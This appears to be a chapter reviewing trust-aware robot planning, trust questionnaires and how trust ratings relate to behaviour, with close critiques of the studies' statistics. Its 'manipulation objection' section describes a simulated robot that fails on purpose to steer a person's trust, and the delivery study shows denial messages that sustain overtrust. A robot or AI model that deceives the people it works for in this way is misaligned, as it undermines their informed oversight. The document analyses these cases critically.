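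A bot in a money game also differs greatly from a car behind a stopped truck. In the trust game, Alice mainly worries that Bob will choose to keep her money, whereas a driver approaching a truck is more likely to wonder whether the car has detected it. Razin and Feigh (2021) observe in *Committing to interdependence* that game theory and research on human–robot interaction developed their theories of trust in relative isolation for more than three decades. Game theorists concentrated on the psychology and strategy of single decisions to trust, while robotics researchers studied what trust consists of and what produces it.

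## Controlled experiments: planning around a person's hidden trust

Anyone who uses PRTL* has to supply the agents' priors and the thresholds at which they act. Experiments with people can provide such numbers, and several research groups have used them to build robots that plan around a person's trust. Most of these robots plan with a POMDP in which trust is the hidden part of the state. The planner needs a model of how trust changes and how it affects what the person does. It uses this model to compute a policy that picks the robot's next action based on its belief about the person's trust.

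Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built one for a robot arm that clears a table together with a person. The table holds three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. The robot reaches for one object at a time, and the person either lets it continue or steps in and moves the object. The team scores points as follows:

| | Bottle | Can | Glass |
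|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot succeeds** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Robot fails** | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| **Person steps in** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

**Trust dynamics.** The model represents trust as a number θ from 1 to 7. After each object, the next value follows a normal distribution with mean αθ + β, where α and β depend on the object and on whether the robot succeeded, the robot failed or the person stepped in. In a made-up example, α = 0.8 and β = 1.4 after a success, and α = 0.6 and β = 0.8 after a failure. On average, a success then raises trust from 4 to 4.6 but leaves it unchanged at 7, while a failure lowers it from 4 to 3.2 and from 7 to 5. Chen and colleagues estimated the real coefficients from 222 people who watched videos of the robot online and answered four questions about their trust after each object. As in the example, people with high trust lost the most after a failure and gained the least after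 a success. When people stepped in, their trust stayed level or fell slightly.

**The person's decision.** The model turns trust into a belief *b* that the robot will succeed with this object, and turns that belief into a choice:

*b* = S(γθ + η)

probability of letting the robot continue = S(*b* × reward for success + (1 − *b*) × reward for failure)

Here S(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), which converts any number into a probability, and the data determine γ and η for each object. Someone who is 90% sure that the robot can lift the glass expects 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 9 = 1.8 points from letting it try, and does so with probability 0.86. At 60% sure, the expected score is −1.8 and the probability is 0.14. For a bottle, the same decrease in confidence lowers the probability only from 0.71 to 0.65, because dropping a bottle loses no points.

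An algorithm then looks for the policy with the highest expected total score. An action can earn points now, reveal how much the person trusts the robot, or change that trust before the robot reaches for a more valuable object. When the robot handles every object well, the best plan is to move the three bottles, then the can, then the glass. People rarely stop the robot from taking a bottle, and by the time it reaches for the glass they have seen it succeed four times.

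### Clearing a table

Chen and colleagues compared this trust-aware robot with one that ignored changes in trust and went for the most valuable objects first, starting with the glass. Both robots always succeeded. Online, 101 people worked with the trust-aware robot and 100 with the other. The first group stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass, and their teams scored higher. In a laboratory test with a real robot arm and 10 people per group, nobody stopped the trust-aware robot from taking the can, and people stepped in 71% less often for the glass than with the other robot.

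The difference in scores was 0.4 standard deviations online (95% interval about 0.1 to 0.7) and 1.5 in the laboratory (about 0.5 to 2.5). The laboratory interval is wide because that experiment had only 20 participants in total. The laboratory effect is probably real, but it could be anywhere from moderate to very large. The online result gives a better estimate of the effect's size, although some online participants paid little attention and all of them were watching videos.

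Trust rose in much the same way in both groups. The trust-aware robot did better because it reached for the glass after trust had risen, whereas the other robot reached for it before. This is a real benefit, but the policy amounts to "start with the easy things", a rule a designer could have written without a POMDP. Testing whether estimating trust during the task adds anything would require comparing the planner with a robot that follows this rule.

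The case for including trust in the model is also weaker here than it looks. Adding trust gives the model more parameters, or adjustable numbers, so it should fit the data at least slightly better even if trust is irrelevant. A common correction, the Akaike information criterion, requires each extra parameter to raise the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by at least one. Chen and colleagues' trust-based model has at least three more parameters than the trust-free model and raises the log-likelihood by 3.03, which is roughly the minimum required. In Sheng and colleagues' data on drivers, the corresponding gain is about 87, which is strong evidence that trust ratings help to predict takeovers, at least among people watching videos of a car.

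In the table-clearing experiments, an early success raised trust more than a late one, contrary to the assumption that only current trust and the latest outcome matter. Using data from the 20 people in the laboratory, Chen and colleagues refitted the model with separate coefficients for the first two objects and the last three, and the new policy moved the can second instead of fourth. A single number for trust therefore leaves out part of the history that shapes it, but including that history enlarges an already fairly large planning problem. The solver they used could handle about 100,000 states, roughly equivalent to a table with nine objects.

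### Choosing a route

Sheng and colleagues adapted this design to the route planner for self-driving cars. In an online study, 100 people each watched nine driving videos, each showing a pedestrian crossing, a stopped truck ahead or an oncoming truck. They said whether they would take over and then rated their trust. The study's ethics rules excluded videos of crashes and near misses, so the model contains no information about how trust changes after the car fails.

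The planner chose between roads on a small map. With the trust model, it picked a route with an oncoming truck, then an empty road, an obstacle and a pedestrian. A planner without the trust model picked a route with the pedestrian first, then the empty road, the obstacle and the oncoming truck. Twenty-two people then drove in a simulator on a moving platform, 11 on each route. Drivers on the trust-based route took over less often, reported higher trust for most of the drive and answered most survey questions more positively afterwards.

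They also scored higher on the planner's reward function, by about 1.3 standard deviations (interval roughly 0.4 to 2.2). The function gives 1 to 3 points when the car handles an incident and none when the driver does. Because the car never failed in this experiment, a higher score means only that drivers took over less often, weighted by the type of incident. If the car had sometimes failed to stop for pedestrians, some of the incidents in which drivers didn't take over would have ended in accidents.

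As with the table, the better plan goes from easy to hard. On this route, drivers' trust rose as they passed the oncoming truck and drove along the empty road, then fell at the obstacle and again at the pedestrian. On the other route, it dropped sharply at the pedestrian and then recovered slowly. The easy-to-hard order made the drive more comfortable, but drivers still lost trust when they faced something risky.

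Sheng and colleagues used PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, to compute the best available compromises between a passenger's trust, distance and energy use. On their map, the shortest route differs from the route with the highest expected trust on arrival, and a third route lies between them. Someone still has to decide how much extra distance to accept for more trust, and the answer might differ between a first ride and a daily commute.

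### Trust in the specification

In both of these planners, trust matters only because it affects the score. Yu and colleagues instead make trust part of the specification. Their car must visit three junctions in order, keep the driver's trust at 2 or above, and arrive with at least a 50% chance that trust is 6 or 7. They took the trust and takeover models from Sheng and colleagues' online study.

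Synthesis for such a requirement is harder than usual, because "the probability of high trust is at least one half" describes the car's belief and not the state of the world. There are infinitely many possible beliefs, so an algorithm can't go through them one by one and mark the good ones. The method has four steps:

1. Treat the belief as part of the state. The car's situation is now its position together with a probability for each of the seven trust levels.
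2. Translate the formula into an automaton, a small machine that records progress: no junction visited, one visited, two visited, task complete.
3. Combine the two, so that each state consists of a position, a belief and a stage of progress. Satisfying the formula now means reaching any state in which the task is complete.
4. Approximate the highest probability of getting there. The algorithm starts with an upper bound of 1 everywhere and a lower bound of 0 everywhere except at completion. It then updates both bounds from the values of the states that can come next, concentrating on beliefs that the car could actually reach, until the bounds at the starting point are close enough, here within 0.01.

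This gave a probability of 0.836 for a journey with three given junctions and 0.729 for a journey with three others.

As the opening discussion of this formula showed, it does not enforce the lower limit on trust. Under the standard meaning of "until", it reduces to

◇(J₁ ∧ ◇(J₂ ∧ ◇(J₃ ∧ HighTrust))).

The fix was to lower the threshold in the definition of LowTrust and apply the limit at every stage of the journey. With a threshold of 0.1, for example, trust would count as low once the car assigned a probability above 10% to the lowest trust level.

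The automaton for the repaired formula has an extra state, "failed", which it enters permanently if trust becomes low before the end. Every journey that satisfies the repaired formula also satisfies the printed one, but some journeys satisfy only the printed one. The computed 0.836 and 0.729 are therefore upper limits, apart from the small numerical error, on how often the model could meet the requirement that Yu and colleagues described in words. The true figures might be nearly as high or much lower, depending on how often trust becomes low along the way.

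The printed rule for updating the car's belief also has a problem. It averages over all possible observations instead of using the actual one, so the car would update its belief the same way after a takeover as after a calm ride. A later definition in the paper makes the belief depend on the observation, so the software may have handled this correctly.

Twenty-one students then drove in a simulator. Each drove four routes, a trust-aware route and a shortest route for each of the two tasks. On the trust-aware routes, 18 of the 21 students satisfied the first specification and 17 satisfied the second.

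| | Predicted | Observed | 95% interval for the observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First task** | 0.836 | 18/21 = 0.857 | 0.64 to 0.97 |
| **Second task** | 0.729 | 17/21 = 0.810 | 0.58 to 0.95 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that these results validate the approach because both observed rates exceed the predictions. The results are compatible with the predictions, but they would also have been compatible with a prediction of 0.65 or 0.95 for the first task, so an experiment of this size could only have ruled out a very bad model.

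The comparison with the shortest route is even less informative. Yu and colleagues report that drivers satisfied the specifications 85% of the time on trust-aware routes and 77.5% of the time on shortest routes. The counts of 18 and 17 total 35 successes in 42 drives, or 83%. The reported percentages instead fit 34 and 31 successes in 40 drives each, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. Either way, the trust-aware routes did better by only a few drives. Treating the 40 drives on each kind of route as independent gives an interval for the difference that runs from about 10 percentage points worse to 25 points better for the trust-aware routes. Detecting a true difference of 7.5 points with 80% probability would require around 420 drives on each kind of route, or somewhat fewer if the same people drove both.

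Drivers' average trust was 4.60 on the trust-aware routes and 4.39 on the shortest ones. A gap of 0.2 on a seven-point scale is small, and Yu and colleagues do not report how much it varied between drivers. In more than 80% of the trust-aware drives, the car arrived with a belief that trust was probably 6 or 7, yet the drivers' average rating was below 5. Their trust may have risen towards the end, but the car may also have overestimated it. Comparing the belief on arrival with the rating on arrival would show whether it did.

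The specification also sets no limit on distance, so a car that reaches its destination before the person's trust is high can keep driving and come back later. In the experiment, a car that had not finished after 20 junctions switched to the shortest route. Longer drives give people more time to get used to the car, which might explain part of any benefit.

The drivers' comments may be more useful to an engineer than the success rates. Watching the car handle the same kind of incident several times did not always raise their trust, and trust that had stayed low for a long time was hard to rebuild. Some said they might have trusted the car more if it had braked earlier for pedestrians. The planner could not have found this option because it chose only the route, yet braking earlier probably delays the trip less than a detour.

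### Several robots and one supervisor

Trust can also guide a planner without appearing in the specification. *Trust-based Multi-Robot Symbolic Motion Planning with a Human-in-the-Loop* (Wang, Humphrey and colleagues, 2017) studies a team of robots that one person supervises. Its temporal-logic formula requires that some robot eventually reach each goal, that no robot move into a square where it has detected an obstacle, and that robots that meet stop and replan before they collide. To find a route, each robot uses a model checker to test whether every possible path *violates* its part of the formula. If some path does not, the checker returns it as a counterexample, and the robot follows it.

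The system estimates the supervisor's trust in each robot from the robot's performance, the supervisor's own performance and workload, and any faults. It gives more goals to robots that the supervisor trusts more. When trust in a robot has risen by more than a set amount, the robot prompts the supervisor to draw it a shortcut by hand, whereas people usually take control because they have lost trust. The supervisor can find shortcuts because the robots' map marks a whole square as blocked even if an obstacle fills only a corner of it, so the robots avoid gaps that a person could see are passable.

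This design's guarantee doesn't depend on the trust model. If the trust estimate is wrong, a robot may receive too many goals or ask for a shortcut at a bad time, but Wang and colleagues prove that the team still reaches every goal, as long as every goal is reachable. By contrast, an error in Yu and colleagues' trust model directly affects whether the car meets its specification. An engineer who can achieve the goal without mentioning trust in the formula gets a more robust proof, but that proof doesn't cover how the supervisor feels.

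The evidence about trust itself is limited. The demonstration ran in simulation with three robots, and written instructions told the operator to report a change in trust by choosing "Gain" when a robot reached a goal and "Lose" when an obstacle forced it to change its path. Reports made this way will follow the robots' performance whatever the operator thinks. The model also lowers trust in a robot that runs into an obstacle on a path the supervisor drew. In one run, the supervisor sent a robot towards an undetected obstacle, and the system then lowered its estimate of trust in that robot and reassigned one of that robot's goals to another robot.

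*Multi-Robot Symbolic Task and Motion Planning Leveraging Human Trust Models* (Zheng, 2022), a doctoral dissertation supervised by Yue Wang, combines a temporal-logic task and a model of human trust into a single reward for the planner. The trust model includes features of the environment, and an experimental method selects trials so that the model can learn from little data. Zheng calls the result the most trustworthy solution, but the reward favours the plan that people trust most, which may not be the one that most deserves their trust.

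### Asking for help

A robot that expects a person to interrupt can ask for help first. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) tested this with a simulated robot that collects objects from shop shelves. The robot succeeded 97% of the time with easy objects and 75% of the time with hard ones, which had something in the way. The team gained 3 points for a success and lost 4 for a failure. If the robot asked for help, the person steered the arm and the team got 1 point, but if the person interrupted without being asked, the team got none.

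Mangalindan and colleagues used the behaviour of 33 people to estimate a model in which trust is either high or low. People almost always let the robot continue with easy objects. With hard objects, they let it continue 94% of the time when trust was high and 43% when it was low. A success with a hard object turned low trust into high trust with probability 0.64, while a success with an easy one never did. This complicates the advice to start with easy tasks, since these supervisors seem to have learned little from watching the robot do what they already expected.

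Under the best policy, the robot never asked for help with an easy object, and it asked for help with a hard one unless the probability of high trust exceeded about 0.73. Eighteen new participants worked with this trust-aware robot and with one that never asked. Their median score was 84 with the trust-aware robot and 69 with the other, and they reported more trust after working with the trust-aware robot.

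This is one of the better results in the field, because each person tried both robots and the scores differed clearly. But tracking trust probably did not produce most of the difference. In the fitted model, a robot that tries every hard object earns about 1.02 points for each, compared with 1 for asking for help. If trust were always high, it would earn about 1.18. Over the 20 hard objects in each session, that difference adds up to only about 3 points, much less than the observed 15. Chance may account for some of the rest, since a failure leaves the score 7 points lower than a success. People may also respond to requests for help in ways that a model with two levels of trust does not capture. A third condition in which the robot always asked for help with hard objects would have been informative.

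Mangalindan and colleagues suggest that asking for help can repair trust, perhaps because the robot seems cautious. They estimate that asking for help with a hard object turns low trust into high trust with probability 0.13, but the stated uncertainty is 0.17, so the true effect could easily be zero. Participants spent little time in the low-trust state, so there were few cases to learn from.

The robot also seems to have learned less than it could from interruptions. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.8 to high trust, reaches for a hard object and is stopped by the person. Under the fitted model, a person with high trust stops the robot 6% of the time and one with low trust 57% of the time. Bayes' rule would lower the probability of high trust to about 0.30, and the model's adjustment for the bad experience would then lower it to 0.28. The printed update skips Bayes' rule and makes only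 the adjustment, which gives 0.56. Under either update, the robot asks for help with the next hard object. Each such request raises this probability a little, so the robot goes back to trying on its own sooner under the printed update, because it starts from a higher value.

All of these planners assume that the person and the robot want the same thing. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption in a simulated reconnaissance mission. At each building, a robot recommends whether a person should wait for an armoured robot or go straight in, and the two may weigh safety against time differently. Trust follows a beta distribution with mean α/(α + β). Good advice adds to α and bad advice adds to β, and the person's own priorities determine which advice counts as good. For example, if α is 6 and β is 4, mean trust is 0.6. If good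 advice adds 1 to α and bad advice adds 2 to β, the next recommendation would raise mean trust to about 0.64 if it is good or lower it to 0.5 if it is bad.

In the simulations, a mismatch between the robot's and the person's priorities reduced trust a lot when threats were common and little when they were rare. A robot that inferred the person's priorities from their choices kept trust high across a wide range of priorities. Bhat and colleagues report that an experiment with people supported this when the robot started with a poor guess about their priorities. In one simulated case, trust was low even though the robot and the person were both extremely cautious. The robot recommended armour because a threat was possible, but the person judged the advice by whether the building contained a threat, and usually it didn't. A planner designed only to increase trust would therefore learn to give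 worse advice.

### Repairing trust after a failure

Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, examined what a robot should say when it has failed. Participants in an online hospital game either sent a robot to deliver medicine or steered it themselves. A robot delivering on its own failed a quarter of the time, and then gave one of four kinds of message. From the choices of 16 people over 60 deliveries each, the researchers estimated how each message affected trust, again with only a high and a low level:

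| Message after a failure | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| **Denial** ("I didn't make a mistake", and a reason) | 0.88 | 0 |
| **Short explanation** | 0.83 | 0 |
| **Long explanation**, including the remedy | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| **Apology and promise** | 0.67 | 0.04 |

Of the messages, denial preserved trust best, and a long explanation was the most likely to restore it. A successful delivery restored low trust with probability 0.21, twice the probability for a long explanation.

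The ranking could easily change with more data. Even if all 16 people had sent the robot every time, there would have been only about 240 failures, or 60 for each kind of message. Every failure came with a message, so the study can't show whether any of them was better than no message. The apology was also at an unusual disadvantage because the robot promised not to repeat its mistake, but each delivery used a robot with a new name, so the participant would not meet the same one again.

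The scoring calls into question whether keeping trust high counts as "repair". A successful robot delivery earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and steering the robot by hand earned 30. With a success rate of 75%, sending the robot earned 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points on average, so participants who wanted points should have steered every time. Sending the robot would have been the better choice only with a success rate above about 87%. The messages that kept trust high therefore encouraged people to make the worse choice and, in the terms used here, maintained overtrust. Mangalindan and colleagues do warn against using denial to deceive people or shift blame, and recommend it only when the robot was not at fault.

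*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) tested apologies with a real four-legged robot. Thirty people used it to fetch foam bricks for a small wall and to count the bricks left in a storage area. After a failure, the robot displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. This restored 44% of the lost trust in the fetching task and 38% in the counting task. Most of the recovery was in answers about interaction and communication, while ratings of competence recovered only partly.

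That pattern is fairly reassuring, because an apology is evidence of how a robot communicates but very little evidence of whether it can count bricks. Competence ratings still recovered somewhat, however. This part of the recovery would be unwarranted under Jacovi and colleagues' test, because trust changed while the robot's ability stayed the same. A long explanation can justify renewed trust if it is true, since a robot whose camera lens someone has cleaned is more likely to succeed next time.

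### The manipulation objection

A robot that plans around a person's trust chooses actions partly for their effect on that trust. The clearest example is Chen and colleagues' planner, which sometimes makes the robot fail on purpose. Their abstract mentions these deliberate failures alongside the experiments with people, but they happened only in simulation.

In those simulations the robot dropped the glass 90% of the time when it tried to lift it, so the person needed to step in. Chen and colleagues allowed the robot to fail deliberately with any object and reduced the reward for success with the bottles. The best policy was to start with the can to test the person's trust. If the person let the robot take it, their trust was probably high, and the robot then dropped bottles on purpose so that the person would be alert when it reached for the glass. If the person stopped it, their trust was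 already low, and the robot went for the glass without failing on purpose first.

A policy that maximised only trust did worse, with an average score of −1.67 against −1.33. It reached for the glass at the very start, when people were most likely to intervene. This preserved their trust because they didn't see the robot fail at its main weakness. The result supports the claim that maximising trust can conflict with maximising performance. The difference is statistically significant because each policy ran 10,000 times, but in this task it was small, at about 0.1 standard deviations.

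The objection is that a robot that fakes a failure deceives the person it works for. It leads them to draw a reasonable but false conclusion from what they see, and it takes away their chance to decide for themselves how careful to be.

Chen and colleagues would reply that the robot is calibrating trust. The person starts out trusting the robot too much and is about to let a wine glass break, and lowering that trust brings it closer to what the robot can do. The robot arm could not speak to warn anyone, and people may ignore warnings anyway. The researchers point out that Tesla tells drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, but drivers who have seen the autopilot perform well for thousands of miles may not listen. A robot also cannot avoid affecting trust, since the person will learn something from whichever object it picks up first.

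This reply works well for the *order* of actions. A robot that starts with the bottles shows the person real successes and could explain why without spoiling the effect. But explaining a faked failure would ruin it, because someone who knew that the robot drops bottles on purpose would learn nothing from seeing it drop one.

The faked failure also does not calibrate trust to the robot's ability on each task. When the robot deliberately drops bottles it can handle well, the person gets a more accurate view of how it will do with the glass but a less accurate view of how it does with bottles. The planner cannot account for this loss of accuracy because it represents trust as one number for the whole robot, a limitation that Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The planner also maximizes the team's score, so it makes the person's beliefs more accurate only when that raises the score, and it would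 induce a false belief if that did.

Even honest demonstrations can mislead people if the designer is wrong about what the robot can do. Sheng and colleagues' planner takes drivers past an oncoming truck and along an empty road before they reach a pedestrian, which makes them less likely to take over for the pedestrian. This is harmless in a simulator where the car always stops. But if a real car handled pedestrians worse than its maker believed, the route would lead drivers to trust it when they might need to take over.

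A designer can rule out deliberate failure by removing it from the robot's possible actions. Chen and colleagues also computed a plan for this case, in which the robot reaches for the glass first, while the person still trusts it little enough to step in. That plan may leave the person unaware of how bad the robot is with glasses. A designer who wants calibrated trust would therefore have to require disclosure as well, such as a light that comes on whenever the robot is likely to fail.

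## Measurement studies: turning trust into a number

A robot that drops a bottle on purpose to lower someone's trust needs a number for that trust, and in most of the experiments above the number came from questionnaires. When Yu and colleagues required trust of 6 or 7 on arrival, they were specifying how a driver would answer certain questions. A driver who scores 6 on those questions might score 4 on others. The meaning of "trust is at least 6" therefore depends on how the questions are worded, and the requirement is useful only to the extent that the answers predict what people do.

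### The main questionnaires

B. M. Muir's 1989 thesis on people who supervise automatic controllers measured trust with four questions, each answered from 1 to 10. *Supplementary Materials for “How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?”* reprints them. One is "To what extent can you count on the system to do its job?" The others concern how predictable the system is from moment to moment, how much faith the person has that it will cope in future, and how much they trust it overall. *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration* explains that predictability, dependability and faith come from a model of trust between people. The psychologists who developed that model had studied romantic partners. Muir's scale has also been used in simulator research on routes for self-driving cars.

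Averaging the four answers can produce strange results. For example, a car that always brakes too late is perfectly predictable. If a driver gives it 10 for predictability and 2 for everything else, the average is 4, twice the overall trust they report.

The most popular questionnaire appeared in a US Air Force report by Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, and in a journal in 2000. They built it from words:

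1. Seven graduate students in linguistics or English described trust and distrust and judged which words had to do with them. This produced a list of 96 words.
2. A further 120 people rated how closely each word was related to trust or to distrust.
3. Another 30 people rated the similarity of every pair among the 30 strongest words, 435 pairs in all.

The researchers used a statistical program to group similar words, then wrote 12 statements to represent the groups. People rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five statements express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system", and seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable". Many researchers reverse the scores for the distrust statements and average all 12.

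Nobody in these three studies rated an actual machine. The statement "The system is reliable" represents a group of words that included honesty, reliability, friendship and love. Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, an online collection of questionnaires for human–robot interaction, point out that Jian and colleagues did not report how they got from words to statements. Another statement is "I am familiar with the system", so getting to know a bad car well raises a driver's trust score for it.

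Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposites because the ratings in the second study had a correlation of −0.95. But the correlation only shows that when people connect a word such as "honesty" strongly with trust, they also consider that word far from distrust. Someone can still feel both trust and distrust towards the same car.

In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) tested the questionnaire on 1,485 people. Each person watched one video of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. In each pair, one system performed well and the other badly. The bad car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian, and the bad chatbot gave wrong answers, such as that the sky is brown. The scores clearly separated good systems from bad ones, and the system's quality accounted for 45% of the variation in trust. But a model with a single trust factor fitted the answers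 poorly. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted better, though it still missed one of the researchers' criteria for a good fit. Across people, the correlation between trust and distrust was −0.70, which is strong but well short of −1.

The second factor might be partly an artefact, since all the distrust items are worded negatively and people may answer such items differently. Either way, passengers with different attitudes can get the same combined score. A passenger who averages 4 on the trust items and 1 on the distrust items scores 5.25, and so does one who averages 6 on trust and 3.8 on distrust. The first is only moderately trusting and the second is confident but fairly suspicious, yet any single threshold on the combined score would classify them the same way.

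Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’*, found that the original questionnaire skews answers towards the positive end, and that at least 100 reports had used it unaltered. A high score may therefore overstate trust.

The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT) is newer and was designed with robots in mind. In Ullman and Malle's (2019) version, people rate how well 16 descriptions fit a robot, from 0 to 7. Eight concern *capacity trust*, such as "skilled" and "consistent", and eight concern *moral trust*, such as "candid" and "has integrity". This is close to Mayer and colleagues' division between ability and the other components of trustworthiness. A later version adds benevolence, with items such as "kind" and "has goodwill".

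People can also answer "Does Not Fit", which the scoring treats as a missing value. *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (Malle and Ullman, 2023) reports that simpler robots attract more of these answers, especially on the moral items. The option sensibly lets each person decide whether a car can be benevolent. But if a driver chooses "Does Not Fit" for every moral item, a specification's statement that "moral trust is at least 5" is neither true nor false for that driver, and the engineer has to decide what the car should do in that case.

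It is less clear that people separate all these dimensions when they judge a particular robot. When 92 people sorted 41 words into groups of their own choosing, five dimensions emerged. But when people rate a robot, the correlations between dimensions are often above 0.5, and the usual statistical analysis finds only two factors. However, Malle and Ullman describe an experiment in which news about an agent's kindness changed its benevolence score more than its other scores, so people probably can distinguish the dimensions when they have a reason to. *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) raises the broader objection that the validation relied on written descriptions of robots, so the measure may not work when people meet one.

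### What changes the ratings

The psychologist Peter Hancock led the first meta-analysis of trust in robots, published in 2011. It began with 29 studies, of which 10 supplied 69 correlations and 11 supplied 47 experimental effects. The average correlation between trust and the factors studied was 0.26, which accounts for only about 7% of the variation in trust. The robot's performance, including its reliability and failure rate, had the greatest influence. Personal characteristics, such as personality and earlier experience, had no significant association with trust.

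The update, *Evolving Trust in Robots* (2021), again grouped the factors into person, robot and context. According to *Extended Interviews with Stroke Patients Over a Long-Term Rehabilitation*, robot factors still had more impact than human ones, but human factors, including satisfaction with the interaction, were now significant too. Satisfaction could be a result of trust as easily as a cause, because people who trust a robot may well enjoy working with it more.

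A newer analysis, *A meta-analysis of vulnerability and trust in human–robot interaction*, distinguishes four ways a person can be vulnerable to a robot. The variables it covers raised trust overall.

These results are a reasonable guide to what a designer should work on first, and they fit the older finding that operators judge machines mainly by competence. *Trust in automation. Part II* adds that any sign of incompetence lowered operators' trust, even one that did not affect the system's overall performance. But a planner needs an estimate of how far one driver's trust will fall after the car brakes late once, which an average correlation across studies with different robots and questionnaires cannot provide.

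### From a rating to a probability

Trust ratings are *ordinal*, so a 6 indicates more trust than a 5 but not how much more. The step from 5 to 6 might be far larger than the step from 2 to 3.

This matters when someone averages the answers. Suppose two drivers both answer 4, and two others answer 1 and 6. The first pair has the higher average, 4 against 3.5. If the seven answers are relabeled 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 10 and 16, which keeps their order, the first pair still averages 4, but the second averages 5.5. The comparison between the pairs therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of labels. Planners that multiply trust by one coefficient and add another, as Chen and colleagues' table-clearing robot does, also depend on the spacing between the labels.

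A threshold on a single answer, such as "6 or higher", avoids the problem because it picks out the same people under any labels that keep the order, but a threshold on an average of several answers can pick out different people when the labels change.

PRTL* and the calibration requirement |*b* − *p*| ≤ 0.05 need the driver's own probability that the car will succeed. The probabilities in Yu and colleagues' planner instead express the car's uncertainty about the driver's rating. The planner could assign a 90% probability to a driver answering 6 without any estimate of whether that driver expects one failure in a hundred trucks or one in a million.

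Kristin Schaefer's questionnaire for robots comes closer to measuring this expectation, because people estimate, in steps of 10%, what percentage of the time a robot will do various things. The items range from "Function successfully" and "Tell the truth" to "Be friendly" and "Be conscious", so averaging the answers does not give the probability of any one event. Steps of 10% are also too coarse for a car that should succeed 999 times in 1,000. An engineer could borrow the format and ask about one contract: "Out of the next 1,000 stopped trucks, how many would this car pass without contact?" The answers would at least be on the right scale, though people are not very good at judging rare events.

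### Ratings against behaviour

One of the better recent comparisons of ratings with behaviour is *Adjust for Trust* (2025), in which people made decisions with help from an AI and regularly reported their trust. The researchers grouped the decisions by the person's last trust rating and compared the groups. Depending on the task, the correlations with trust were:

| Behaviour | Correlation with trust |
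|---|---|
| Switching to the AI's answer | 0.80 to 0.95 |
| Over-reliance | 0.50 to 0.78 |
| Under-reliance | −0.90 to −0.74 |

Grouping decisions before correlating them with trust, as was done for these figures, makes the correlations much larger. Suppose there are equal numbers of decisions at trust ratings of 1 to 5, and people switch 40%, 45%, 50%, 55% and 60% of the time. The correlation between the ratings and these group averages is 1, but the correlation between the rating and a single decision is only about 0.14, so the rating would be of little help in predicting what someone does next. The results are good evidence that trust and reliance rise together on average, but they do not show that a car could predict one driver's takeover from that driver's rating.

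The table also shows that people with higher trust accepted more bad advice as well as more good advice, which is a reason to be careful about setting a lower limit on trust.

Other studies found less agreement. In *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), people worked with a partner they believed to be an AI, a robot or a human. During the task, they rated their trust in the human partner higher than in the robot (3.66 against 3.30) but relied on the human less (22% of the time against 28%). The human also scored lower on the MDMT (3.31 against 3.87), so the two trust measures ranked the partners in opposite orders. With about 33 people per group, each of these differences could be due to chance. *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017), a survey of the field, describes an experiment with pilots in which the automation's reliability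 affected the outcome but had no measurable effect on the trust pilots reported.

Behaviour can also be misleading evidence of trust. *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* cites a study whose participants followed a robot's instructions partly because they were enthusiastic about taking part in an experiment. Agreement with a machine can mislead too, since a doctor who reaches the same diagnosis as an AI may have ignored it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI when they should. In 20 of them, people decided in several steps, which makes it possible to record their answers before and after the AI's advice. The review cites recent evidence that trust ratings do not reveal whether reliance is appropriate. Appropriate reliance means accepting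 good advice and rejecting bad advice, and one overall rating cannot show whether someone can tell the two apart.

Some researchers compare one rating with another instead. In *When To Seek Help* (2024), the study of a robot that asks its supervisor for help, people rated both their trust and their reliance. The fitted line was

reliance = 0.63 × trust + 3.27,

so a trust rating of 4 goes with a reliance rating of about 5.8, and 8 with about 8.3. Reliance ratings varied more among people with low trust, which is awkward for a planner, because those are the people whose behaviour it most needs to predict.

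### Two drivers who both answer 6

Suppose Nadia and Tom use the same car and both rate their trust in it at 6 out of 7. Nadia's rating means she expects the car to safely pass 995 out of 1,000 stopped trucks. Tom rates more generously, and his 6 means he expects it to safely pass 900. Over the next 20 trucks, Nadia takes over once and Tom eight times.

Nadia and Tom both satisfy the specification "trust is at least 6." If the car succeeds 999 times in 1,000, Nadia's belief is 0.004 too low, while Tom's is 0.099 too low and fails the calibration requirement. A planner that uses their average takeover rate of 22.5% is wrong about both. Raising the threshold to 7 would not help, since the car would have to increase Nadia's trust, which is already about right.

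They could also behave differently even if they held the same beliefs. If Tom has a child in the back seat, he may take over at a level of risk that Nadia accepts.

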